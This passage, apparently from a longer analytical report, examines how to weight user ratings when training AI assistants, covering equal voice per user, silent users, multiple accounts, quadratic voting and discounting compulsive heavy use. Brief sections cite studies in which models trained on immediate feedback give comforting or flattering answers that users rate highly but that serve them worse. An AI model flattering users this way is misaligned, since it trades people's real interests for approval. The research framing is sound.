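The scale also depends on which options are available. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that adding or removing an option that is worse for everyone can change the ranking of the others, as Arrow had already observed. Suppose one user prefers warm answers to plain ones and another prefers plain to warm. If these are the only options, they tie at 1 each. Now add an insulting version that both users rank last. The first user hates insults so much that plain answers now score 0.9 for them, while warm answers score 0.5 for the second user. Plain answers now win by 1.9 to 1.5. This is awkward for a language model because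 nobody can say what the worst possible answer is. Raters see only samples from an infinite space of possible answers, as Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*.

Equal voice in training only approximates this rule. Averaging a person's ratings divides their voice among subjects in proportion to how many ratings they give on each. That division matches their budget only if they rate most where they care most.

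### Dividing by the number of ratings

In code, equal voice takes one extra division. The developer divides each user's summed loss by that user's number of ratings, then averages over the *N* users:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{j\,\in\,u}\ell_j$$

This is equivalent to drawing a user at random and then drawing one of that user's ratings at random.

The division also brings practice in line with theory. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the target of reward learning as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one answer to another. But the standard training loss sums over comparisons, so it misses that target if heavy and light raters disagree.

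Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, use this division and describe it as "one person, one voice". They train on small batches of comparisons and, to keep the updates stable, divide the weighted loss in each batch by the batch's total weight. This partly undoes the weighting, especially when batches are small. In a batch of one comparison, the weight would cancel out and training would revert to per-rating weighting. Drawing users first and then their ratings, without weights, avoids the problem.

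### A trial with a citizens' panel

Sana and colleagues tested a form of equal voice on real models, using 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people from PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics. They fine-tuned three versions of Meta's open Llama models at each of three sizes: 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The first version trained on the full pool without weights. The second trained only on the 5,737 comparisons of a 145-person panel, drawn by the kind of lottery that selects citizens' assemblies. Quotas made the panel resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The third used the full pool but weighted each person by their chance of being drawn for such a panel. For the panel and reweighted versions, they divided each person's loss by their number of comparisons.

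The test used a 75-clause constitution that about 1,000 US adults had written and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions per clause and ranked the models' answers five times for each question. At 8 billion parameters, the reweighted model beat the full-pool model 52.0% of the time (95% interval 50.6% to 53.4%), and the panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8% of the time (60.2% to 63.4%). The models finished in the same order at all three sizes.

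These results don't show what equal voice does by itself, because Sana and colleagues changed demographic representation at the same time. To isolate it, they would have needed a model trained on the full pool with the division by rating count but no demographic weights. They also trained a model on 230 raters marked in PRISM as representative of the US. They mention no division by rating count for that model, and it still ranked above the reweighted one. PRISM's raters were also study participants who averaged about 41 comparisons each, so their counts probably vary much less than those of a product's users, which would have left equal voice little to correct.

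The two changes together are unlikely to explain the size of the panel's win. Sana and colleagues prove that the panel's training loss, averaged over every panel the lottery might draw, equals the reweighted loss. Something else must therefore explain why the panel model won by almost 12 points over an even split and the reweighted model by only 2. They drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The models also received equal numbers of updates, so the panel model went through its small dataset about 20 times, while the full-pool model went through its data twice. When Sana and colleagues cut the panel model's updates by more than a third, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the model still saw each comparison about 12 times. The two models with the smallest datasets took the top two places, so repeated training on the same data may have contributed to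 the panel's win.

### The one-time visitor

Equal voice gives a one-time visitor the same say as a daily user, who has more at stake. This objection is strongest when people's use of the assistant is stable and doesn't depend on how it behaves.

How much people use an assistant often depends on whether they like it. Suppose 100 people try one. Half of them like it, come back for 20 days and give a thumbs-up each day. The other half dislike it, give one thumbs-down and leave. The pooled approval rate is 1,000 out of 1,050, or 95%, although only half of the people approved. Counting every rating equally gives the most influence to people the assistant already suits and very little to those who left. A company that wants to know why people leave should count each user once.

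A company could still require a minimum period of use before a person's ratings count, much as towns require residence before people can vote. This would screen out idle visitors, but also many people who left because they were unhappy, so the length of the period matters.

### Users who never rate

Giving every rater an equal voice still leaves out the users who never rate. Conitzer and colleagues distinguish the people an AI system affects from the smaller group whose feedback the developer collects. In the Google logs, at least 170 of 372 developers never rated anything. No weighting based on rating counts can give them a voice, because they have no ratings to weight.

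Let *q* be the share of users who rate, and suppose that raters approve of some behaviour at rate *p*_R and silent users at rate *p*_S. Equal voice among raters gives *p*_R, which differs from the average over all users by

$$p_R-\left[q\,p_R+(1-q)\,p_S\right]=(1-q)(p_R-p_S)$$

If 5% of users rate, and approval is 70% among them and 50% among the rest, using only the raters overstates overall approval by 19 points. Weighting each user equally, instead of each rating, reduces this error only if occasional raters resemble silent users more than heavy raters do. That seems plausible, but a company would have to ask some silent users to find out.

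Elections ignore abstainers, but they take place on a known date with known consequences, whereas a thumbs-up button is easy to overlook and its effect on training is invisible. This difference weakens one reply a defender of equal voice might make, that silent users had the same button as everyone else and so had the equal opportunity to express a choice that Dahl's criterion demands. Demographic weights like those of Sana and colleagues are a more practical answer, but they remove the error only if raters and silent users in the same demographic group agree on average. That is doubtful when raters and silent users differ in how expressive or how satisfied they are.

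A better answer is to invite a random sample of users to rate, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest for cases where a developer can't ask everyone. If 2,000 users each judged one answer, the standard error of the approval rate would be about 1.1 points, far less than the 19-point error above. The sample wouldn't be perfect, because some people would ignore the invitation. But if everyone who accepts gives the same number of ratings, the per-rating and per-user averages are identical, so the developer doesn't have to choose between them.

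### Accounts are not people

A company sees accounts, and one person can open several. Conitzer and colleagues call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from voting with more than one account. They note that this property matters for internet votes but not for a show of hands in a meeting.

Suppose a rule gives *n* ratings from one account a total weight of *n*ᵃ, and a user splits *n* ratings evenly over *k* accounts. Each account has *n*/*k* ratings, so the user's total weight becomes

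$$k\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{a}=k^{\,1-a}\,n^{a}$$

Splitting therefore multiplies the user's influence by *k* to the power 1 − *a*. The user gains nothing with per-rating weights, where *a* = 1, but multiplies their influence by *k* under equal voice, where *a* = 0.

To see how much this matters, suppose 1,000 honest users give 100 ratings each, and one manipulator gives 1,000:

| Rule | Gain from *k* accounts | Manipulator's share, one account | Manipulator's share, 1,000 accounts |
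|---|---|---|---|
| Per-rating (*a* = 1) | none | 1% | 1% |
| Square root (*a* = ½) | √*k* | 0.3% | 9% |
| Per-user (*a* = 0) | *k* | 0.1% | 50% |

Equal voice limits a manipulator most when everyone has one account, and least when people can freely create more. Only weights proportional to the number of ratings, which give up equal voice, keep users from changing their influence by splitting or merging accounts. For splitting and merging to have no effect, the weight function must satisfy *w*(*m* + *n*) = *w*(*m*) + *w*(*n*) for all rating counts *m* and *n*, and only proportional weights do.

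Per-rating weighting still rewards extra clicking. The obvious defence is to cap the number of ratings per account, but a cap makes extra accounts worthwhile again. With a cap of 200, the manipulator would need only five accounts to make all 1,000 ratings count.

Equal voice therefore depends on checking who is behind each account. A company could count only accounts with a verified phone number or a paid subscription, which would make each extra voice more expensive. But this rule would also exclude people who can't pay or don't want to identify themselves, and a family of four sharing one subscription would still have only one voice.

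## The case for letting strength of preference count at a cost

Neither equal voice nor counting every rating reliably reflects how much people care. Another approach is to let people put extra weight behind a preference if they give something up in return. This idea comes from work on elections, where equal votes also don't reliably reflect how much voters care.

### An intense minority and a lukewarm majority

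In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), Robert Dahl considered a group in which slightly more than half the members mildly prefer one policy and everyone else passionately prefers another. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, quote his view that even people who normally accept majority rule might find it intolerable in such a case.

Kendall and Carey illustrate the problem with two couples deciding after dinner whether to play bridge, go to the movies, listen to chamber music on the radio, or sit and chat. Three of them have only mild preferences. Mr. Smith is too tired for bridge or a movie and has listened to chamber music all afternoon, so he feels very strongly about staying in and chatting. Kendall and Carey observe that some theorists think Mr. Smith should clearly get his way, even if the other three agree on something else, because they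 give up little and the group avoids a quarrel.

Kendall and Carey deny that intense preferences should win just because they are intense. They worry more that a majority may lose the goodwill it needs to carry out its decisions if it ignores how strongly the losers feel. *Willmoore Kendall and the Deliberate Sense of the Community*, a review essay, explains their further point that pure majority rule allows no exceptions. Anyone who wants to give the minority its way has to appeal to some other value, such as justice or stability, and should design institutions for that value from the start.

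Kendall and Carey thought that people weigh intensity by knowing one another well enough to anticipate reactions, not by using a formula. Friends having coffee can do this unaided, but a large and varied country needs elaborate institutions. They thought the US Constitution provides these through deliberation by representatives and checks that make it hard to act on a slim majority. They doubted that polls asking whether people agree "strongly" or "mildly" measure intensity usefully.

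According to the study notes in Wikisum's *Dahl*, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule can solve the intensity problem, including judicial review and equal representation of the states in the Senate. He thought shared values protect minorities better than rules do.

An AI company can't rely on its users to anticipate one another's reactions, since most of them will never meet. It can reduce the problem by letting each user choose some things individually, such as whether answers are warm or plain. Carey (1972), in *Majority Rule Revisited*, argued that people can claim an equal voice only with others whom a decision affects equally, and recommended leaving decisions to the people involved where possible. But the company still has to choose a default setting, and it won't let users decide some things, such as when the model should refuse a request.

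### Saving votes for what matters most

People have a reason to exaggerate if a company asks them how much they care. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) notes that intensity is hard to observe and easy to misreport, so people who care a lot may have to give something up to prove it.

Alessandra Casella proposed a method called storable votes in 2005. As Hill describes it, committee members can abstain on proposals they care less about and cast more votes on those they care more about. Each extra vote on one proposal therefore leaves a member with one fewer for the others.

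The three users in the earlier example each divided a budget of 1 between an assistant's warmth and the length of its answers. A put 0.9 on warm answers, while B and C put most of their budgets on short ones. If each user has two votes and puts both on the issue they care about most, warm answers win 2–0 and short answers win 4–0. This outcome has the greatest total utility, and issue-by-issue majority voting did not produce it.

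Storable votes work less well when preferences are more even:

| User | Warmth | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 for warm | 0.40 for long |
| B | 0.40 for plain | 0.60 for short |
| C | 0.45 for plain | 0.55 for short |

If everyone again puts both votes on their main issue, A wins on warmth by 2–0, although B and C together have more at stake in plain answers (0.85 against 0.60). B and C could force a tie by each moving one vote to plain answers, but only if they guessed what A would do. The votes show which issue each person cares about most, but not how much more they care about it.

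### Why the price is a square

Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, attribute this fault to the flat price of votes. With storable votes, a tenth vote on an issue costs no more than the first. A blog post also titled *Quadratic Voting* (The Big Questions, 2018) shows why a flat price fails. If a vote is worth $2 to one person and $4 to another, the second person should get twice as many votes. But if each vote costs $3, the first person buys none and the second may buy quite a few.

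In quadratic voting, each further vote on the same issue costs more than the one before. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 in total, and three cost 9. Everyone starts with the same number of credits and can save them for later decisions.

Let *d* be the amount a voter would gain, measured in credits, if option A beat option B. Let *p* be the amount by which the voter thinks each extra vote raises A's chance of winning. Casting *v* votes for A then has an expected net benefit of

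$$p\,d\,v - v^2$$

The voter should keep buying votes until the next one costs as much as it's worth. Setting the derivative to zero gives *pd* = 2*v*, so

$$v = \frac{p\,d}{2}$$

If *p* is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Voters who prefer B have a negative *d* and cast negative votes. The votes add up to *p*/2 times the sum of everyone's *d*, which is positive exactly when A's supporters stand to gain more than B's supporters stand to lose. So in theory people choose for themselves the weights that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires, and nobody else has to measure their stakes.

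Other powers don't have this property. If *v* votes cost *v*ᵃ, the same calculation gives votes proportional to *d* to the power 1/(*a* − 1). As *a* falls toward 1, the keenest voter outbids everyone else, and as *a* grows large, everyone buys one vote. Lalley and Weyl prove that only quadratic prices give the right result for every combination of stakes. They say that a flat price, as in storable votes, leads to dictatorship by the most intense voters. That claim seems too strong when everyone has only a few votes, but A's undeserved win on warmth is a mild example of intense voters dominating.

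In an example with 100 users, 60 prefer plain answers, each by 100 credits, and 40 prefer warm answers by a larger amount. If each vote seems to users to raise an option's chance of winning by two percentage points, each plain supporter casts 0.02 × 100 / 2 = 1 vote, so warm answers need more than 60 votes to win. The table shows how many votes they get, scaled in every column so that each plain supporter casts one.

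| Stake of each warm supporter | Total stakes, warm to plain | Equal votes | Price *v*^1.5 | Price *v*² | Price *v*³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 credits | 12,000 to 6,000 | 40 | 360 | 120 | 69 |
| 200 credits | 8,000 to 6,000 | 40 | 160 | 80 | 57 |
| 140 credits | 5,600 to 6,000 | 40 | 78 | 56 | 47 |

With the quadratic price, the minority wins in the first two rows, where it has more at stake in total than the majority. It loses in the last row, as it should, because it has less at stake in total there, even though each of its members cares more than each member of the majority. With the lower power, the minority wrongly wins the last row, and with the higher power, it wrongly loses the middle row.

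The result depends on demanding assumptions. Voters have to agree on how much effect a vote has. If the warm supporters in the last row thought their votes were twice as effective as the plain supporters thought theirs were, they would buy 2.8 votes each and win by 112 to 60. Voters also have to act independently and start with a fair distribution of credits. Finally, credits need other uses, because someone who never expects to vote again loses nothing by spending all of them on the current decision, however little they care about it.

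### Dividing a fixed budget

A single vote among millions almost never decides anything, so it's hard to imagine users estimating *p*. A ballot with many questions and a fixed budget avoids this problem. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) analyses such a system, in which each voter divides a set number of credits among several two-option decisions.

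Suppose a voter has *B* credits that are worthless outside the ballot, and a stake of *u*ₖ in decision *k*. If a vote seems equally likely to matter on every decision, the voter should make the sum of *u*ₖ*v*ₖ as large as possible while spending exactly *B*. The solution is

$$v_k = \sqrt{B}\,\frac{u_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j u_j^2}}$$

The size of *p* no longer matters. Someone with 100 credits and stakes of 4 and 3 in two decisions casts 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, using 64 and 36 credits. In the storable-votes example that went wrong, A would now cast 8.3 votes for warm answers, while B and C would cast 5.5 and 6.3 for plain ones, so plain answers would win, as they should.

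Someone with stakes of 400 and 300 would also cast 8 and 6 votes. A fixed budget shows how a person's concerns compare with each other, but not how they compare with anyone else's. Like relative utilitarianism, it gives people who barely care as much total influence as people who care a great deal.

### Trials of quadratic voting

Laboratory experimenters can pay participants according to which option wins, so they know each person's stake. Lalley and Weyl report that in early experiments, people's votes were generally proportional to their stakes, with some noise. Participants didn't behave exactly as game theory predicts, but the outcomes were much closer to the best possible than those of equal voting.

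Lalley and Weyl also cite simulations of small groups, in which quadratic voting rarely lost more than a few percent of the possible welfare and equal voting sometimes lost nearly all of it. Weyl co-wrote the simulation work. However, a reference entry also titled *Quadratic Voting* reports that Goodman and Porter found the method optimal only under restrictive conditions, which generally don't hold.

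Georgescu and colleagues note that quadratic voting has had few real-life applications. Lalley and Weyl mention its use in polls and surveys, where they say initial studies show significant improvements over existing ways of asking people what they want. In a 2019 trial, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank more than 100 spending bills. Each member had 100 credits, enough to put nine votes on one bill and have 19 credits left. The trial suggests that busy people can use the method, but we can't tell from it whether members voted in proportion to their stakes, because nobody knew what those stakes were.

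### What a click lacks

Users give up nothing comparable when they rate an assistant's answer. A click takes about a second, and rating one answer doesn't limit their ability to rate others. Someone who cares slightly can therefore click as often as someone who cares a great deal.

Most people probably don't click to gain influence, either. One rating among millions has almost no effect on the model, many users don't know that it has any, and a heart may be just a friendly goodbye. Because users don't have a limited number of ratings to allocate and probably aren't trying to influence the model, the number of clicks contains little information about how much someone wants the model to change.

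In quadratic voting, a person's votes on an issue equal the square root of the credits they spend on it. It's tempting to conclude that a developer can get the same benefits by taking the square root of each user's rating count. This would work in one imaginary case. Suppose people click only to gain influence, and each click costs them effort worth *k*. A weight of *w* then takes *w*² clicks and costs *kw*², so the best choice is

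$$w = \frac{p\,d}{2k}$$

If *k* and *p* were the same for everyone, weight would be proportional to stake, as in quadratic voting.

Real rating counts depend on how many messages a user sends and what fraction of them the user rates. If those are *m* and *q*, the weight is the square root of *mq*, which doesn't include the stake *d*. Suppose a programmer who mildly prefers plain answers rates 400 messages out of 10,000. A widower who talks to the assistant about his grief, and cares a great deal that it's warm, rates one out of 100. The square root gives the programmer 20 times the widower's weight instead of 400 times, but the person who cares less still gets more say.

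Lalley and Weyl's theorem is about credits that people could have spent on something else, so it gives no reason to prefer a square root of raw rating counts to a cube root or a cap. A developer may still have good reasons to use a square root, such as limiting the influence of very heavy raters.

### A budget for users

To apply the theory, a company would have to make influence scarce. It could give each verified user 100 credits every three months to spend on a ballot of ten questions about the assistant's default behaviour, such as how warm it should be, how long its answers should be, or how often it should ask for clarification. Casting *v* votes on a question would cost *v*² credits, so a user could cast ten votes on one question or about three on each of the ten.

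The credits a user spends on a question must equal the square of their total votes on it. If the company counted each rating separately, a user could put one credit on each of 100 ratings of warm answers and get 100 votes instead of the ten that 100 credits should allow, the same gain as from splitting one account into many. The company could prevent users from spreading credits across ratings by holding a separate ballot or by deciding which ratings concern the same question, but the second is hard in ordinary conversation because one answer can be warm, long and wrong at once.

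It also matters what the company does with the votes. In the first row of the table with 100 users, warm answers won by 120 to 60, so the company should make warmth the default. If it instead used the votes as weights in pooled training, the effect on welfare, under the assumptions of Wojtowicz and colleagues, would be the same as a lottery that picks warm answers two-thirds of the time. That would achieve only a third of the possible improvement over a coin toss. Ordinary ratings could still go into training, especially for factual errors, where people mostly agree.

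Some researchers measure strength of preference in money. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) collects feedback on language models through people's willingness to pay, partly because raters often find it hard to put a number on quality, even with a rating scale. Money is a familiar measure, but a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one. Lalley and Weyl warn that voting with real money may be unjust for this reason. Giving everyone an equal stock of credits avoids the problem.

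### Free time, collusion and effort

People with more free time could dominate any system in which users gain influence through effort. In the formula *w* = *pd*/(2*k*), someone whose time is worth a fifth as much as another person's gets five times the weight for the same stake. Equal credits remove this advantage as long as users can't earn more by using the product. Reading the ballot would still take time, but ten minutes every three months is a much smaller barrier than rating hundreds of answers.

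Effort can still show how much people care. Hill models an election with two voters on one side of an issue and one on the other, in which voters can take action that requires some sacrifice before the candidates choose their policies. The action shows the candidates which voters care intensely, though it doesn't affect who wins, and the candidates sometimes adopt the minority's policy as a result. Hill finds that this can raise total welfare. A company could similarly give more attention to users who write detailed complaints. The drawback is that users can't recover the effort they spend showing how much they care, whereas credits they don't spend on one question remain available for another.

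Collusion is a harder problem. Suppose a coalition of *g* users with the same stake *d* agree to vote for the good of the whole group. Each member counts the gains of all *g* members and buys *pgd*/2 votes, which is *g* times as many as before. In the last row of the table, where the minority rightly lost by 56 to 60, a coalition of three would raise the minority's total to 64.4 and win. That mistake would do fairly little harm, since the two sides' total stakes were almost equal. But if each warm supporter had a stake of only 50 credits, a coalition of ten could still win the vote for the minority by 65 to 60, although the minority's total stake would be 2,000 credits against the majority's 6,000.

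Lalley and Weyl are less worried about collusion. They cite work by Weyl that allows for it and finds that quadratic voting rarely loses much welfare. One reason for optimism is that each member of a coalition has an incentive to cheat. In the coalition of ten, a member who promised five votes would do better to cast half a vote, save nearly 25 credits and let the others spend theirs on the campaign. If the company keeps ballots secret, the others can't check. The incentive to cheat is less reassuring when the colluders are devoted fans who want to do their part.

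A fixed budget limits the damage. With 100 credits, a user can cast at most ten votes on one question, which leaves nothing for the other nine. Someone who cares equally about all ten would normally cast about three votes on each, so colluding roughly triples their influence on one question. But the same limit restrains sincere minorities. In the earlier example of one user with a 100-point preference against 99 users with one-point preferences, the one user can cast only ten votes, and so wins only if the others cast about a tenth of a vote each or less. Extra accounts would bring extra budgets, so the company would also need the identity checks that equal voice requires.

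Finally, most users wouldn't bother to vote. Few people even click a heart, and voting with credits, where the number needed rises with the square of the votes cast, takes far more effort. Inviting a random sample of users would help, as it would with ordinary ratings, especially if the company paid them for their time and provided software that shows how many credits each vote takes, so that nobody has to square numbers. Passionate users would then appear in the sample roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the credits would let them show how much they care.

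## The case for discounting heavy use

Equal voice and credit budgets limit heavy users' influence to be fair to everyone else. Another reason to limit it is that someone's hundredth message of the evening may reveal less about what they want than their first, since by then they may be continuing out of habit. If so, a developer who counts every rating equally misjudges what heavy users themselves want.

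### When choices reveal what people want

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. In the simplest version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, X is at least as good as Y for a person who picks X when Y is available. By this test, a user who keeps chatting at 2 a.m. prefers chatting to sleep. Some economists think a preference is just a pattern of choices. Their critics reply that preferences are states of mind, and that people's choices don't always match them.

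People's choices can be better evidence of what they want than their words. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) asked 267 people to choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, and then to write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given only a person's choices predicted 74% of that person's later choices, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions. But lotteries involve little of the temptation that makes people stay up too late. The agents were also scored on how well they predicted further choices, so an agent that learned someone's bad habits would have scored well.

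*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five conditions that make choices less reliable: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and good and bad effects that come at different times. A chat at 2 a.m. meets at least the last condition, because the user enjoys it at the time and is tired the next morning.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

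In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare online platforms to a well-meaning party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, assuming the guest wants more. The guest may have been hoping that the host would move the bowl out of reach.

In their model, a person goes through a series of items, such as videos or, in this case, an assistant's answers. The person has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's preferences count as the person's real ones.

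- While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v̄* on average. Each item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.
- After each item, the reflective self remains interested with probability *q* and is done with probability 1 − *q*. Once it is done, further items are worth nothing to it but still cost *W*.
- Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*. If it does, the person goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave.

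A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self is done, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v̄* − *W*. The second lasts as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each at a cost of *W*. Adding the phases gives the expected session length *T* and the expected gain *S* to the reflective self:

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

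If the expected gain is negative, the reflective self foresees this and never starts a session, so the formulas apply only to people who start one.

Suppose *v̄* = 4 and *W* = 1 for two users, Ana and Ben:

| User | *q* | *p* | Answers wanted | Answers after that | Session length | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 | 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 10 × 3 − 3 = 27 |
| Ben | 0.75 | 0.9 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 4 × 3 − 9 = 3 |

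Both sessions last 13 answers on average, but Ana gains nine times as much as Ben. Ben keeps coming back because he still does better than if he stayed away. He would gain 12 if he could stop when he was done.

We couldn't tell Ana and Ben apart even with a complete record of session lengths. A session's length depends on two independent waiting times, one governed by *q* and the other by *p*, and swapping the two probabilities only changes which wait comes first. They therefore have the same mix of short and long sessions. If they also rate the same fraction of answers, any rule based on rating counts gives them the same weight.

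A company that tries to lengthen sessions can make Ben worse off without noticing. Suppose it gradually raises *p* and changes nothing else. At *p* = 0, Ben reads 4 answers and gains 12. At *p* = 12/13, he reads 16 and gains nothing. If *p* rises any further, he stops coming, so the company sees his use rise steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the value that maximises use always leaves the user with no gain.

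### Where extra use stops being evidence

Kleinberg and colleagues also derive how many items the reflective self wanted, on average, in a session of a given length *t*. With β = *q*/*p*, and *p* and *q* unequal, the number is

$$\frac{t\beta^t}{\beta^t-1}-\frac{1}{\beta-1}$$

Multiplying this by *v̄* and subtracting *Wt* gives the expected gain from the session:

| Session length | Wanted by Ana | Ana's gain | Wanted by Ben | Ben's gain |
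|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 17.7 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 42.1 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 35.0 | 100.1 | 6.0 | −16.1 |

Ben wanted no more than about six answers on average, however long his session was. Ana wanted all but about five of the answers in her long sessions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove in general that, beyond some length, longer sessions are better for the user if *q* is greater than *p* and worse if *p* is greater than *q*. Discounting long sessions therefore makes sense for people like Ben but not for people like Ana.

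A company can't tell from session lengths alone which kind of user it has. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they were with a session or how long they had wanted it to last. Ana would answer 10 on average and Ben 4. The company could also show a reminder to take a break. If many people leave as soon as they see it, they had probably been ready to stop for a while.

A user usually has to write something before an assistant's next answer appears, which interrupts the impulsive self, so *p* may be lower than for videos that play automatically. The model also describes only whether people stay, not how they judge what they see. Someone who chats too late into the night may still give flattery an honest thumbs-down. The argument for a discount is therefore stronger for signals taken from use itself, such as whether the user replies within ten minutes, than for deliberate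 ratings.

### Heavy use as a plan

Heavy use that looks compulsive may also be part of a sensible plan. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) describe a person who chooses how much to consume over a lifetime, knowing how today's consumption will affect tomorrow's. Past consumption builds up a stock *S*, which fades at rate δ. If *c* is current consumption, the stock changes at the rate

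$$\dot S = c-\delta S$$

The person is potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. Becker and Murphy show that this happens when

$$(\sigma+2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

Here σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, α_cS measures how much past consumption adds to the benefit of consuming now, and −α_SS measures how quickly extra stock becomes less beneficial or more harmful. People who care less about the future are therefore more prone to addiction.

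Becker and Murphy apply the theory to work, jogging, religion and music as well as to cigarettes and heroin. They call an addiction beneficial if the stock of past consumption makes the person happier or raises their earnings. A programmer who gets better at using an assistant, and so uses it more, would be an example.

The theory also explains why people quit abruptly. Present and future consumption reinforce each other, so a small change in circumstances can switch the best plan from heavy consumption to none. A user who suddenly deletes an account might be Ben escaping his impulsive self or a rational planner whose circumstances have changed. Becker and Murphy similarly compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't, and who will marry once the long-term benefits sufficiently exceed the short-term losses.

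If this is right, addictive behaviour needs no more attention from governments than any other consumption choice, as Røgeberg (2020) explains in *Addiction Classics*. A developer would likewise have no reason to discount heavy use as evidence.

Smokers do look ahead to some extent. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that smoking fell after US states enacted cigarette taxes but before the taxes took effect. Becker and Murphy's theory predicts this, but Gruber and Koszegi show that people with inconsistent preferences, who plan ahead but don't fully control their later selves, would react the same way. The two theories have very different implications for policy, because under the second a government should also consider the harm smokers do to themselves. Gruber and Koszegi estimate that this would raise the best tax by at least a dollar a pack.

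Other evidence for the theory of rational addiction is weaker than it looks. In *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, Auld and Grootendorst applied the standard statistical test to aggregate data and found apparent rational addiction to milk, eggs and oranges, because steady consumption produces a false positive on the test. People also differ in how far they plan ahead. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* reports that younger and less educated smokers behave much more myopically than older and better educated ones.

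Like Gruber and Koszegi, a company has difficulty telling planned use from compulsive use. The two can look similar in its logs, but only compulsive use justifies discounting a user's feedback.

### Forms a discount could take

The simplest discount is a cap on how many of a person's ratings count. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, unwanted use comes at the end of each session, so a cap per session fits the argument better than a cap on the total. Suppose someone with Ben's *p* and *q* rates 200 answers. He would have wanted about 106 of them if he rated them in 40 sessions of 5, but only about 30 if he rated them in 5 sessions of 40. A cap on the total would treat the two cases alike, while a cap of 10 per session would count all 200 ratings in the first case and 50 in the second.

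A developer could instead give each further rating gradually less weight. If surveys showed Ben's pattern, the developer could give a session of 40 answers a total weight of 6. The surveys would have to cover each kind of use separately, since the same person might be like Ana when writing code and like Ben when chatting.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, describe a milder weight that the phone maker OPPO uses in Xiaobu, an assistant with over 150 million monthly users. A model suggests questions when someone opens the assistant, and it learns from whether people click on them. Shi and colleagues sort users into groups by how active they are and give each record the weight

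$$w=\sigma(\text{average click rate}-\text{group's click rate})+0.5$$

with click rates in percentage points and σ here the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. If the average click rate is 1%, a group that clicks on 2% of suggestions gets a weight of about 0.77. A member of that group who supplies 100 times as many records as an average user still has 77 times as much influence, so the rule does little to offset very large differences in use.

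In a live test, this weight raised the click rate from 0.78% to 0.85% among users who had previously clicked less than average, and left it at about 2% among the rest. Shi and colleagues wanted to stop very active users from dominating the training data, not to protect those users from compulsive use. They measured only exposure and clicks, so we can't tell from the test whether anyone was better off.

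The most direct remedy is to ask for ratings after people have had time to reflect. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, first to evaluate models and later, if the responses prove valid, to train them. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may deserve a thumbs-up at the time, but weeks of them can delay the user from looking honestly at the situation.

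The human study in *RLHS* (2025) supports asking for ratings later. Participants talked to a model before deciding whether to buy something, rated the model, and then rated it again after getting hindsight information. A model trained on immediate feedback got marginally higher first ratings than one trained with hindsight, but significantly lower second ratings. Its first ratings also didn't correlate significantly with how well it had actually served participants. A single rating can therefore mislead, and discounting heavy users wouldn't fix that.

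The wording of the question matters too. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they valued in an assistant with how they rated its answers. People who said they valued a quality preferred models that others saw as strong on it, but they did not prefer answers that scored higher on textual measures of it. A company would probably learn more by asking "Are you glad you had this conversation?" than by asking about general priorities. It could also help people reflect before they give their preferences, as *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) does through a guided dialogue with a language model.

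### Paternalism

A company that discounts heavy use seems to be telling adults that they don't know what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry warns that paternalism is hard to avoid when someone else decides which of a person's preferences matter for that person's welfare. A common answer appeals to the preferences people would have after careful, calm and well-informed thought, but those are hard to discover.

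Part of the objection is mistaken. A discount limits how much people's ratings change a model that others also use, but they can still use the assistant as much as they like. Counting every rating would give Ben's impulsive self more influence the longer it keeps him using the assistant.

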